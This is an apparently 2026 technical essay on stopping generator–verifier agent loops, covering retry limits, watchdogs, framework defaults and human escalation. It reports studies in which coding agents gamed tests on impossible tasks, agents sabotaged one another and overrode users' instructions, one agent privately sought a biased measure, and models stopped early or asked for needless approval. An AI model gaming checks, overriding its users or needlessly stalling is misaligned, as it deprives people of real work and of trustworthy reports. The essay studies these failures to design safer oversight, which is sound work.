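If some tasks are much harder than others, the chance of passing should fall from round to round, because the easy tasks are solved first. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) has data to test this. Arimbur gave seven models 257 short programming problems, returned the error message after each failure, and allowed five attempts. His cumulative results imply the following chances of passing for problems still unsolved at each attempt.

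| Model | First attempt | After 1 rejection | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 64% | 38% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 58% | 23% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 25% | 8% | 4% | 3% |

The last columns rest on very few problems, but the decline is clear. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had a constant 64% chance of success on each attempt, it would have solved 99% of the problems in five attempts, but it solved 93.8%. If 6% of the problems were impossible for it and it had a 64% chance on each attempt at the rest, its success rate would be 54%, 43%, 27% and 13% after one, two, three and four rejections. The actual decline is steeper, so a limit based on $\pi_n$ would, if anything, have allowed slightly too many attempts here.

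In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) allowed three inexpensive models up to ten repairs on code generation, test generation and code translation. Most of the gains came from the first three or four repairs, and there was almost no gain after the fifth to seventh. The gains shrank most slowly when the models wrote tests through an ordinary chat, where the third repair still raised the number of completed tasks by 11.5% and the fifth by 5.9%, while the tenth added nothing. How quickly the gains shrank depended more on the tool and its feedback than on the model. *TDD-Agent* (2026) shows a similar levelling off around rounds six and seven.

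These are short tasks with automatic tests, and most of the models are well behind the best of late 2026. On longer jobs, a round can produce new evidence. *EvidenT* (2026) presents a system that repairs software packages that fail to build. In one of its test sets, the share repaired rose from 43.4% with two rounds to 53.9% with the maximum of three. Fixing one fault often let the build proceed to a later stage, where the next fault became visible. According to *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026), later rounds of security repair help when the guidance is specific and the edit is local, but when a repair touches many files, they often go into dealing with side effects.

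More rounds can also make the work worse. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe a repair step by two probabilities: $\alpha$, that it fixes bad work, and $\beta$, that it breaks good work. If the current draft is good with probability $g$, another repair changes that probability by

$$(1-g)\,\alpha - g\,\beta,$$

which is positive only while $g < \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. In their experiments this threshold ranged from 29% to 95%, so the same confidence in a draft could be a reason to continue in one setting and to stop in another.

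Five compulsory repairs reduced the share of correct answers to school mathematics problems from 70.0% to 11.6% in a deliberately difficult setting with a small model, but raised it from 74.0% to 87.5% in a favourable setting. The drop came from repairing drafts regardless of the verifier's verdict. When the loop stopped as soon as most of eight verifier calls approved the draft, accuracy was 69.0%, close to where it started. A critic that always finds another objection, as in the outage notice example, would keep a loop making such harmful repairs.

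Wu and colleagues tested a rule that keeps the best draft so far and replaces it only if a new one wins at least five more of the eight votes. With a verifier that could hardly tell good answers from bad, 79.3% of final answers were correct under this rule, compared with 80.3% with no repairs and 5.7% after five compulsory repairs. A loop that gives up should likewise return its best draft, which may not be the most recent one.

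### Setting the limit

A developer with logs doesn't need to assume a constant $p$. For each $n$, the logs show what share of the cases with $n$ rejections passed in the next round, and that share can replace $p(1-\pi_n)$ in the stopping rule. It counts wrong approvals as successes, however, so a person has to check a sample of them. Let $a_n$ and $b_n$ be the probabilities that the next round ends in a correct or a wrong approval, and let $W$ be the cost of a wrong one. Another round is then worth running while

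$$(a_n + b_n)\,H - b_n W > c.$$

An approval saves the person's time now whether it is right or wrong, but a wrong one costs $W$ later. In the example with $2 rounds, $20 for the person's time and a 10% chance that the task is impossible, the limit falls from seven rejections to four if the verifier accepts 2% of wrong work and $W$ is $200. If $W$ is $1,000, even the first attempt is worthwhile only if a person checks the result.

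Without logs, about five rounds is a reasonable starting limit for short coding tasks with good tests. In Kiecker and colleagues' experiments, most of the gains came from the first attempt and the first three or four repairs. QED's acceptance rate suggests that proof search and long builds need more rounds.

When many tasks share one budget, the loop can also set a task aside and return to it later. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compares retrying each task until it passes with "reset and discard", a method that moves on to other tasks and drops the solved ones. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, with a perfect verifier and a budget averaging one attempt per problem, retrying until success solved 33.6% and reset and discard solved 81.3%. With three times the budget, the two methods were almost level, at 98.3% and 99.0%. Reset and discard mainly prevents a few hard tasks from holding up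 the others. The remaining tasks still need a limit, because an impossible task will fail each time the loop returns to it.

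## What happens when a watchdog or a limit fires?

A limit on rejections determines when a loop stops retrying, but not what happens to the case afterwards. The program might report an error, pass on the last draft, start the work again or ask a person. Engineers developed careful rules for handling program failures long before language models existed, and most agent frameworks use simpler ones.

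### Why a heartbeat misses a livelock

A watchdog is a component outside the agents that acts when an expected signal doesn't arrive in time. The original watchdog is a hardware counter that counts down to zero, and the running program must keep resetting it to its starting value. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero and the hardware restarts the machine.

A restart doesn't remove the cause of a fault. In 1997, a watchdog kept restarting the computer on NASA's Pathfinder lander on Mars. A low-priority task was holding a resource that a higher-priority task needed, so the higher-priority task missed its deadline. The fault returned after each restart until engineers on Earth reproduced it and sent a fix.

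A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. Kubernetes, a system for running programs on groups of servers, can run a similar check. By default, it checks a program every ten seconds and restarts it after three failures in a row. The billing agent would pass every check, because its control program responds promptly while the generator edits code and the verifier runs tests. A heartbeat can therefore reveal a crash or a freeze, but not a livelock.

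The control program can fix this by resetting the watchdog only when the work improves. Let $m_0$ be the progress measure for the starting version and $m_t$ its value after round $t$. The program resets the watchdog in round $t$ only if

$$m_t > \max(m_0, \dots, m_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the watchdog fires after three rounds without a reset. The billing agent reaches 39 passing tests in round 1 and never beats that figure, so the watchdog fires after round 4 at the latest.

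The watchdog must compare each result with the best earlier value, not with the previous round. An agent that alternates between 38 and 39 passing tests beats its previous result every second round, and a watchdog that counted this as progress would never fire.

This rule also limits the length of the whole loop. If the measure is a whole number from 0 to $K$, it can set a new record at most $K$ times. With at most $W$ rounds between resets, the loop lasts at most $(K+1)W$ rounds. For forty tests and $W = 3$, that is 123 rounds, even if every improvement comes in the last allowed round.

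A measure with no upper limit, such as the billing agent's count of repaired tests, gives no such guarantee. The control program should also take the measure from the verifier's results, because a generator that reports its own progress can report progress on every attempt, as GPT-4o did for a hundred versions. The watchdog needs a time limit too, in case a model call hangs.

Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a watchdog for background tasks in Claude Code. When a goal has been waiting on these tasks for 30 minutes, the program lists the ones still running and prompts the model to fix or stop any that are stuck. It checks again an hour later, then every two hours. If the session is idle, the program starts at most three of these checks before it waits for the user. Earlier versions had no cap. Because the alert goes to the model, it helps only if the model can recognise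 the problem.

### Supervisors, queues, circuit breakers and backoff

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, limits how often crashed processes can be restarted. An Erlang system consists of many small processes, and supervisor processes restart those that crash. Each supervisor allows at most $R$ restarts within $T$ seconds. If more are needed, it stops everything beneath it and then itself. The supervisor one level up treats this as the failure of one of its own processes and either restarts the whole group or shuts down too.

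The default is one restart in five seconds, which suits programs that crash immediately but not agents. If failures come $d$ seconds apart, the supervisor gives up only if

$$R\,d \leq T.$$

A pair that fails every three minutes would therefore restart forever under the default settings. To stop it after five restarts, the developer would have to count restarts over a period of at least 15 minutes. Limits at different levels multiply, so ten restarts at each of two levels allow about a hundred in total. A supervisor responds only to crashes, so the control program would have to treat a rejected draft as a crash.

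When the top supervisor gives up, the application shuts down. By then the failure has moved up through several programs, but a person learns of it only if something else is monitoring for the shutdown.

A message queue keeps each failing task separate from the rest, so other work continues. The queue holds tasks for worker programs and delivers a task again if the worker that took it doesn't confirm that it has finished. In Amazon's Simple Queue Service, a developer can name a second queue, called a dead-letter queue, for tasks that keep failing. Once a task's deliveries exceed a limit, ten by default, the service moves it there, where it remains available for inspection.

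This is the closest of the older designs to escalation, but nobody is required to read the second queue. By default, a standard queue deletes a message after four days, counted from when it entered the original queue. A case that kept failing for a day before the transfer would therefore be deleted three days after it. A developer can set a longer period and add an alarm based on the number of messages waiting.

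The service also keeps a separate count for each message. If the generator confirms each task and submits its revised draft as a new message, the count restarts at zero and the billing agent's drafts can circulate indefinitely. The limit can also fire when there is no loop, because the service counts deliveries rather than failures. By default, the queue offers a task to another worker after 30 seconds unless the first worker requests more time, so a slow but healthy agent could use up all ten deliveries without a single rejection.

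When too large a share of a program's calls to a service fail, a circuit breaker opens and blocks further calls. After a pause, it allows a few test calls and closes again if enough of them succeed. By default, the Java library Resilience4j opens its breaker when at least half of the last 100 calls have failed, waits 60 seconds and then allows ten test calls.

A breaker protects the service and doesn't track individual tasks. A verifier's rejection normally arrives as a successful call, so the breaker won't count it unless the developer configures it to. Even then, the billing pair would run 100 rounds before the first pause, then ten more after each one-minute wait, and the breaker would never stop them permanently.

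Kubernetes also slows repetition without ending it. Under its long-standing defaults, it restarts a crashed program after 10 seconds, then after 20, 40 and so on, up to a maximum delay of five minutes:

$$\text{delay}_k = \min(10 \cdot 2^{k-1},\ 300)\ \text{seconds}.$$

A program that always crashes immediately would restart about 288 times a day. If each restart ran a $2 round before the crash, the daily bill would be about $576. Once the program has run normally for ten minutes, the delay resets to ten seconds, so an agent that fails every eleven minutes hardly slows down. Kubernetes has a separate setting, called a Job, for tasks that are supposed to finish. By default, Kubernetes retries a Job six times and then marks it as failed.

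### What agent frameworks count

| Framework | Default limit | What it counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 10,007 | Super-steps in one run | An error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 | Turns in one run | An error, or a message the developer wrote in advance |
| AutoGen round-robin chat | None | Messages, or another condition the developer chooses | The conversation so far, with the reason for stopping |
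| CrewAI | 20 | One agent's steps on a task | The agent has to give its best answer |
| Google ADK loop | None | Passes through the loop | The next agent receives the last draft |
| Claude Code stop hooks | 8 | Refusals in a row without a tool call | The turn ends with a warning |

LangChain defines a super-step as one stage of a LangGraph run, in which all the parts of the graph that are ready run at the same time. A generator and a verifier that take turns use two super-steps per round, so the default limit allows about 5,000 rounds. At two minutes and 50 cents a round, the loop would run for a week and cost $2,500 before the error appeared. Many tutorials still give the old default of 25, which would have stopped the loop after about 12 rounds.

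Super-steps don't correspond one-to-one to model or tool calls. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi reports a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that stayed under a limit of 50. Another developer, pawel-twardziak, worked out from the source code that tools running in parallel share one super-step, so the run probably used no more than 35 super-steps.

His reply also gives a formula for the number of model calls that fit under a limit $L$ if tools run after every call but the last. Let $A$ be the number of added steps that run once per run, and $M$ the number that run before or after every model call. Then the number of model calls $N$ satisfies

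$$N \leq \frac{L-A}{M+2}.$$

With a limit of 50 and no added steps, the agent can make 25 model calls. One added step of each kind reduces this to 16. A developer who adds a monitoring step may therefore shorten the agent's runs without intending to.

The OpenAI Agents SDK limits the number of turns in a run, where a turn is one model call together with any tools it uses. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a run that exceeds the limit raises an error unless the developer supplies a fixed reply to return instead, such as a request to narrow the task. Tessl's copy of the version 0.6.0 documentation lists the default as ten turns. The count restarts with each new run.

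AutoGen leaves the stopping condition to the developer. Its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, checks each workflow before running it. The checks Microsoft lists include whether the parts fit together and whether the program can reach every part from the start, but not whether the workflow has a way to end.

When a CrewAI agent reaches its step limit, the framework tells it to give its best answer and passes that answer on as the result. A developer can also attach a "guardrail", a check that sends unacceptable work back to the agent. If the work still fails after three retries (the default), CrewAI raises an error, which makes it clear that the work never passed, as the step limit does not.

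### "Escalate" in Google's framework

In Google's Agent Development Kit, "escalate" means leaving a loop, not calling a person. According to Google's *Class LoopAgent*, a loop runs its agents in order until one of them escalates or the loop reaches an optional maximum number of iterations. If the developer sets no maximum and no agent escalates, the loop never ends.

Google suggests using the "escalate" signal when a condition is met, such as a document being good enough, so an agent that escalates is often reporting success. According to Google's description, the tool that a model calls to leave the loop sets two flags, "escalate" and "skipSummarization", and returns an empty reply, so nothing goes to a person.

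Control doesn't return to a parent agent, either. The developer places another agent after the loop to act on the result. In Google's example, a "refiner" revises a draft up to three times and a "publisher" then publishes it. The example has no verifier, but if one were added, the publisher would receive the draft in the same form whether the verifier had approved it or the three passes had run out. An auditor who searched the code for "escalate" could easily conclude that unresolved cases reach a human, when they would go straight to publication.

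### A limit that tool calls reset

A stop hook in Claude Code is a check that runs when the agent finishes responding. It can block the agent from stopping and send it back with a reason, so the hook acts as a verifier and the agent as a generator. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, hooks can send the agent back at most eight times in succession. Claude Code ignores a ninth refusal and lets the agent stop. Any tool call by the agent sets this count back to zero.

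In every round, the billing agent calls a tool to edit the code, so its count would never get past one. The cap stops an agent that only argues with its verifier, but not one that keeps making useless changes.

Anthropic's guide to hooks advises developers to check whether a hook has already made the agent continue and, if so, to let the agent stop. This ends the loop after one retry, but the second attempt goes through unchecked.

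The "/goal" command sets up a similar loop without programming. After each turn, a small model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's condition is met, not yet met or impossible. An "impossible" verdict ends the loop and records a failure with the reason, which is the outcome needed in the billing case. But this evaluator can't open files or run commands, so it would detect the contradiction only if it appeared in the generator's messages. Anthropic also offers an experimental verifier that can inspect files, but it can't return "impossible".

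For these loops, Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* recommends "explicit turn caps", such as stopping after five tries. The user writes the cap into the condition, and the evaluating model decides from the conversation whether the agent has reached it, so no counter enforces it. The condition "all tests pass, or stop after 20 turns" is true after 20 turns even if tests still fail, so the evaluator could reasonably judge it met, and Claude Code would record the goal as achieved. Macedo says a well-designed loop never counts an exhausted budget as success.

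### Errors, drafts, restarts and people

None of the six limits in the table sends an unresolved case and its record to a named person by default. Two raise an error, three return what the agents have produced so far, and Claude Code's returns control to the user. Returning control comes closest to asking a human, but it works only if someone is watching the session. When a script runs Claude Code unattended, the default text output shows nothing until the run ends.

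OpenAI's coding agent has a more direct way to involve a person. Its stopping conditions, described in *Using Goals in Codex*, include a budget limit and "a blocker that requires user input". The second takes effect only if something recognises the blocker.

Raising an error when a limit fires is safer than returning a draft, because an error is hard to mistake for success. But the error goes to the program that started the run, and the completed work can be lost. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer describes runs that hit the turn limit after apparently completing some of the work. The developer caught the error and tried another round, but got the same error and still couldn't retrieve the output.

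LangGraph's error also withholds the result, unless the program has saved the state or received it step by step. The reply to nirgi recommends separate limits on model or tool calls that end the run normally. Programs that use the result then "still see a completed run", as the reply says of a similar time limit. That is convenient for a chat assistant, but it hides the fact that the run got stuck. In the method from LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, the graph tracks its remaining steps and returns its current state just before the limit. This hides the problem too if nothing marks the result as unfinished.

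Designers can easily confuse ending a loop with an error and returning its current draft. In Liu's calculus, the formal rule returns the current draft when no rounds are left, but one of the paper's examples treats the same loop as stuck, which is a kind of error.

None of the six limits restarts the work, but the software around the agents may. If nothing catches LangGraph's error, the program crashes, and Kubernetes can restart it with another 10,007 super-steps. The limits multiply, as with Erlang's supervisors, so a case from an Amazon queue with the default limit of ten deliveries could run for about 50,000 rounds before it reached the dead-letter queue.

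Restarts can also repeat actions that have already affected the outside world. LangGraph saves its state between super-steps, so an interrupted step starts again from the beginning. A step that had already emailed a customer could email them again. LangChain therefore tells developers to write steps that can safely run twice.

Some developers restart their agents on purpose. Macedo describes the "Ralph loop", which gives the agent the same prompt with an empty history each turn and keeps all its work in files. A fresh start might help an agent whose long history keeps leading it back to the same idea. It wouldn't help the billing agent, because the files would still contain the contradictory tests.

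### Hard limits and progress-based limits

A hard limit is useful because it needs no judgment. It is also harder to attack, because nothing the agents write can change a counter kept outside them. *When Agents Do Not Stop* considers attackers who use documents, web addresses or support tickets to make an agent repeat its actions. Such text could mislead a model that judges whether the agents are making progress.

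Hard limits can also stop useful work. LangChain acknowledges that complex graphs can reach the limit without being stuck, and tells developers to raise it in that case. But raising it weakens the protection. A default of 10,007 super-steps will rarely interrupt a productive agent, but it will let an expensive loop run for days.

A progress-based limit can stop the billing agent after four rounds and still let a productive agent run for a hundred, but its reliability depends on how it measures progress. Claude Code's stop-hook cap is in effect a progress-based limit that counts any tool call as progress, so the billing agent can keep looping as long as it calls tools. A stricter measure could stop an agent that is doing useful work, because an agent can look stuck while it reorganises a program so that new tests can pass.

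The harm from a premature stop depends on what happens to the interrupted work. If the program discards it, the whole run is wasted, so developers have good reason to set the limit high. If the program saves it, someone can review the case and let the agent continue from the last saved step. The reply to nirgi makes this point about LangGraph, where saved state turns the error into a pause. A premature stop then causes a delay and takes a few minutes of a person's time, so developers can set a much lower hard limit.

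The two kinds of limit also work together. Macedo's design for a loop includes both a budget ceiling and a detector for lack of progress. The reply to nirgi recommends choosing call limits to suit the product, then setting LangGraph's limit to five to ten times the most super-steps a run should need, so that only a faulty run would reach it. In the billing loop, a progress-based watchdog would fire after round 4. If its measure of progress kept rising anyway, a hard limit of thirty rounds would catch the loop. The control program should store both counts with the case, outside the agents' memory, because a restart would otherwise reset them to zero.

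## Can the agents be relied on to ask for a human?

None of the six framework limits sends an unresolved case to a named person by default, but the agents could do so themselves. In agent-initiated escalation, the generator or the verifier decides that a person has to settle the case and asks for one. The developer gives the agents a way to ask, such as a tool or an agreed phrase.

### For and against leaving it to the agents

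The main argument for relying on the agents to ask for a human is that they can read the dispute. After round 2, a counter shows only that the billing agent has had two rejections, which is normal. The generator has also seen which tests failed, so it has enough information to work out that no code can pass both tests. In the earlier example with $2 rounds and a 10% chance that the task is impossible, the number of rejections justified calling a person only after the seventh. An agent that asked after the second would save five rounds, or $10. It could also tell the person that the company's rounding rule needs to be decided.

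The main argument against relying on the agents is that they would have to report the loop using the same judgment that failed to end it. An agent that expects its next edit to pass has no reason to ask for help. It may also lack evidence of the loop, because the control program may have dropped the earlier attempts from its input.

The longest-running loops tend to be those in which the agents are least likely to ask for a human, because asking ends the loop. Suppose that an agent never asks in half of all stuck cases, and in the other half has a 50% chance of asking in each round. On average, it has a 25% chance of asking in round 1. If that chance were the same for every case in every round, the agent would ask within ten rounds in 94% of cases. With this split, it asks in only about 50%. After five rounds, the agent will never ask in 97% of the stuck cases still running.

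### Tasks that cannot be done as specified

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what coding agents do when no correct program can pass the tests. They altered 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 shorter programming problems, all taken from two existing collections. In the "one-off" version of each task, one test expects an answer that contradicts the written description. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different answers from the same calculation, as in the billing agent's case.

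The agents had instructions to follow the description and leave the tests alone. They could submit up to ten times in a run and learned which tests had failed. No honest solution could pass, so the share of tasks passed is the share in which the agent found a way around the check.

All eight models date from 2025. On the software projects, GPT-5 improperly passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, although its instructions told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. On the one-off version of the shorter problems, it improperly passed only 2.9%.

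The wording of the instructions mattered a lot on the shorter problems. In the conflicting version, GPT-5's rate was 92% under a loose instruction to pass the tests and 1% under a strict instruction to stop and explain. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, was still 33% under the strict instruction. The strict instruction also helped less on the software projects, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%.

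Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised improper passes on the conflicting software tasks from 33% to 38%, while raising the success rate on the ordinary ones from 80% to 83%. A verifier that keeps rejecting work on an impossible task can therefore lead some agents to a false acceptance, which no limit on rounds would catch.

Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task submit a phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run at once. On the conflicting software tasks, GPT-5's rate of improper passing fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate, which started at 50%, fell much less. The option reduced performance on solvable tasks relatively little.

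In the standard set-up, an agent that stopped to explain the fault still had to take its remaining turns. The large drop for GPT-5 suggests that it could often recognise a contradiction but needed a report that would end the loop. However, the rate doesn't show how often it asked for a human, because an agent that didn't pass may have asked for one or run out of turns.

A developer also can't assume that a model that stops polishing at the right time will report an impossible task. In Stroganov's experiment, the two Claude models always declared themselves finished and GPT-4o rarely did. Here the exit helped an OpenAI model most and a Claude model only a little. The two experiments used different model versions, so their results don't contradict each other.

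If an agent doesn't report a problem, a second model can't reliably catch it. When Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to review the records, the models detected 86% to 89% of the improper passes on the shorter problems but only 42% to 65% on the software projects. Some agents had given a plausible technical justification, and the reviewing model accepted it. Hiding the tests from the agents worked better, cutting improper passes to nearly zero, but it also reduced honest success.

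### Newer models with conflicting orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with 2026 models in which several agents had contradictory tasks. Three copies of the same model each had to convert one shared program into a different programming language. Only one could succeed, and each agent's work undid that of the others. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran each model 120 times and watched each run for four hours.

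Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With the later Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of those one agent had first won by force and then reversed its win.

Agents can reach a truce without asking for a human. In many of the runs that ended well, they explained the conflict, removed their harmful code and asked a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent assigned to Rust privately looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust. These contests ended the dispute, but the agents made a decision that belonged to their users. Anthropic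 doesn't report how many truces included a request for a human, so the 98% can't serve as an escalation rate.

Another experiment in the same series tested whether an agent speaks up when it alone knows something important. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models, over 400 runs per model. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time. So in a larger team, one agent may notice that the requirements conflict without the team ever acting on it.

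### How often agents stop to ask in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In a blog post about the study, the software vendor Cosmic says that Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks and people interrupted in 7.1%.

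The reasons for stopping matter more than the totals here:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

These reasons account for 92% of the stops, and none of them is a report that the agent is stuck or that the requirements conflict. Such reports must be in the remaining 8% or counted under a broader category. In the 17% of human interruptions that occurred because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, a person noticed the problem first.

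Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Claude also classified the reasons itself. A user was present in these sessions, so they can't show what an agent does when it works overnight. Among Anthropic's business customers, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic considers these estimates upper bounds. At least a third of the calls on complex tasks, where an agent is most likely to have a question, therefore showed no sign of anyone who could answer it.

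Newer models can also stop too soon. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the model sometimes ends a turn at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout, or asks for approval it doesn't need. To keep it from ending turns early, Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to "avoid stopping while you still owe work the user asked for".

Developers may want to tell an agent to persist so that it makes fewer unnecessary requests for help. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks are impossible and the agent asks for help on nine of them. If it also asks on one in five of the solvable tasks, it makes 18 unnecessary requests, so two thirds of its requests are false alarms. But an instruction to persist can suppress the useful requests too. The billing agent must still give its user a working repair in every round, so it needs a clear exception for work that can't be done as specified.

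In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes asking Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same family, why a scrollbar had appeared in his software and then leaving his computer. He returned to find the agent opening web browsers and navigating to the faulty dialog, although he had not told it to use a browser. This is one anecdote about a solvable problem, but it shows that an agent may respond to an obstacle by improvising when its user is away.

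### How the laboratories run their own loops

By its own account, OpenAI relies heavily on its agents' judgment. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product for which Codex wrote all the code. Codex reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents and revises "until all agent reviewers are satisfied". People may review the result but don't have to. Codex calls a person "only when judgment is required".

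Lopopolo doesn't define when that is or mention a limit on the number of rounds. Runs on a single task regularly last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep. Requiring every reviewer to approve also makes an endless loop more likely, as a long checklist does, because each reviewer may wrongly reject acceptable work.

Early in the project, the agent turned to Lopopolo when it was stuck. According to Tessl, whenever it asked him to do the same thing twice, he built a tool that made the request unnecessary. That works well for recurring chores, but a tool can't decide which rounding rule a company wants. A team that automates requests away therefore still needs a way for agents to bring decisions to a person.

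In an Anthropic search for security flaws, 45 agents examined 15 open-source projects and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent acted as arbiter and made the final decision on whether each finding was new and valid. An arbiter can end a dispute that would otherwise continue indefinitely, but it can also be wrong. If it runs on the same model as the other agents, it may share their mistakes. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 identical agents independently gave their work the same name.

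The agents that produced the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 usually tested each intermediate statement before any of them tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false statement that one reviewer had passed after arguing that it was true. Another agent worked through a specific case, found a counterexample and reported it before work on a proof began. The same check would have stopped the generator and verifier from trying to prove that $n^2+n+41$ is always prime.

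The agents could often correct a false statement without a person because they had written it themselves. In one case, they corrected a statement and completed the affected branch of the proof in under three hours. The people on the project wrote only the one-line goal, and Anthropic reports that they limited their mathematical input to occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. The billing agent doesn't have the authority to correct its tests.

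A later experiment removed even that guidance. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. One agent led, and the other 999 were told to ask it if a task was unclear, so their questions went to another program rather than a human. The control program sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going.

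| Account | What settles a disagreement | When a person takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Lopopolo, product development | Approval by all agent reviewers | When the agent decides that the task needs judgment |
| Anthropic, security flaws | The arbiter agent | None mentioned for these decisions |
| Anthropic, Fermat in August | Checks by other agents, and Lean for proofs | Occasional comments on priorities |
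| Martin, Fermat with 1,000 agents | The lead agent for unclear tasks, and a grader for proofs | No researcher directed the work |

These projects show that agents can resolve many disagreements without help. But the two Fermat runs had a goal that mathematicians already knew to be true and a verifier that leaves little room for opinion, so they provide little evidence about tasks that can't succeed until a person changes the requirements. OpenAI's project is closer to that situation, but Lopopolo gives no figures on how often the agents asked for a decision or how often they should have.

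### What an outside limit adds

Zhong and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between giving agents a way to ask for a human and imposing an outside limit. The comparison applies GPT-5's rates to 100 software tasks with conflicting tests. It assumes that every request reaches a person, and that every case still open when the limit is reached goes to a person too.

| Safeguards | Wrongly accepted | Reach a person | May continue forever |
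|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54 | 0 | 46 |
| A limit | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| A way to ask | 9 | At most 91 | The rest |
| Both | 9 | 91 | 0 |

The rows without a limit are probably too favourable, because the experiment capped every run and further retries could have produced more improper passes.

The comparison is a strong reason to let agents ask for a human. A retry limit alone would not prevent the 54 false acceptances, because those loops end before reaching it. An agent that can report the conflict has an alternative to getting around the check, and giving GPT-5 this option prevented 45 of the 54. The benefit depends on the model and would be much smaller with Claude Opus 4.1.

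The evidence doesn't support removing the limit. Whether an agent reports a conflict can depend on a few words in its instructions, and a new model version may behave differently given the same instructions. The 2026 results are encouraging for Mythos 5, but they measure settlements between agents, not requests for a human. Without a limit, a loop can run indefinitely if the agent fails to ask for a human even once.

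Developers can test their own agents by planting contradictions in ordinary tasks, as Zhong and colleagues did, and counting the requests for help. They should repeat the test whenever they change the model or the instructions. Even if an agent reports all 50 planted contradictions, its true rate of missing them could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence, since $0.94^{50} \approx 0.05$. Developers therefore need an outside limit for the contradictions an agent misses.

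## Which protocol structures guarantee escalation?

An outside limit catches contradictions that the agents don't report, as long as it covers the whole loop and escalates the case to a person when it runs out. Under a few conditions, a developer can prove that every case will be accepted or escalated by a known time, whatever the agents write. Most common structures fail to meet at least one of those conditions.

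### A protocol that always hands over

Take one generator, one verifier and a control program that neither agent can change. For each case, the control program stores a counter $n$, which starts at $N$, the number of attempts allowed. It then follows these steps:

1. If $n = 0$, hand the case to a person and stop.
2. Lower $n$ by one and save it.
3. Call the generator, and wait at most $T_g$ for the work.
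4. Call the verifier, and wait at most $T_v$ for the verdict.
5. If the verdict is an approval, accept the work and stop. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

A late, failed or unreadable reply counts as a rejection.

Before round $t$, the counter stands at $N-t+1$. It reaches zero after $N$ rounds, so round $N+1$ can't begin. Each round takes at most $T_g + T_v$, plus a short time $\varepsilon$ for the control program's own work. The loop therefore ends no later than

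$$D = N\,(T_g + T_v + \varepsilon).$$

The program can end only with acceptance in step 5 or the handover in step 1. If the verifier hasn't approved the work by time $D$, the program has handed the case over. With twelve attempts, each allowing eight minutes for the generator and two for the verifier, $D$ is about two hours.

The reasoning is much older than language models. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, proved that a program ends by showing that each step "decreases some entity which cannot decrease indefinitely". He credited the underlying ideas to Perlis and Gorn.

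Both parts of that condition are necessary, because a quantity can fall every round forever. If a control program lets each round spend half the remaining budget, then starting from $10, the rounds cost $5, $2.50, $1.25 and so on, and the budget never reaches zero. A whole-number counter can't do this, because only finitely many whole numbers lie between it and zero. A money budget also works if every round costs at least some fixed amount, such as a cent.

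Floyd's method proves a property of a whole program by checking one step at a time. In the state machine of a generator–verifier loop, the developer must check that every transition back to Generate lowers the counter, which doesn't require predicting what a model will write.

The guarantee can stop a search too early. Floyd acknowledged that some programs, such as one that searches for proofs, lose power if they must always end. A generator and verifier limited to twelve attempts at a theorem will miss any proof they would have found on the thirteenth. Escalation makes that loss recoverable, because the person can allow more attempts.

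### What each condition prevents

The control program has to store the retry count and do the subtraction itself. If the generator keeps the count in its own notes, the count may disappear when the control program shortens the generator's history, and the generator then starts again from one. A count that a model reads from the conversation, as with Claude Code's "/goal" command, has a similar weakness.

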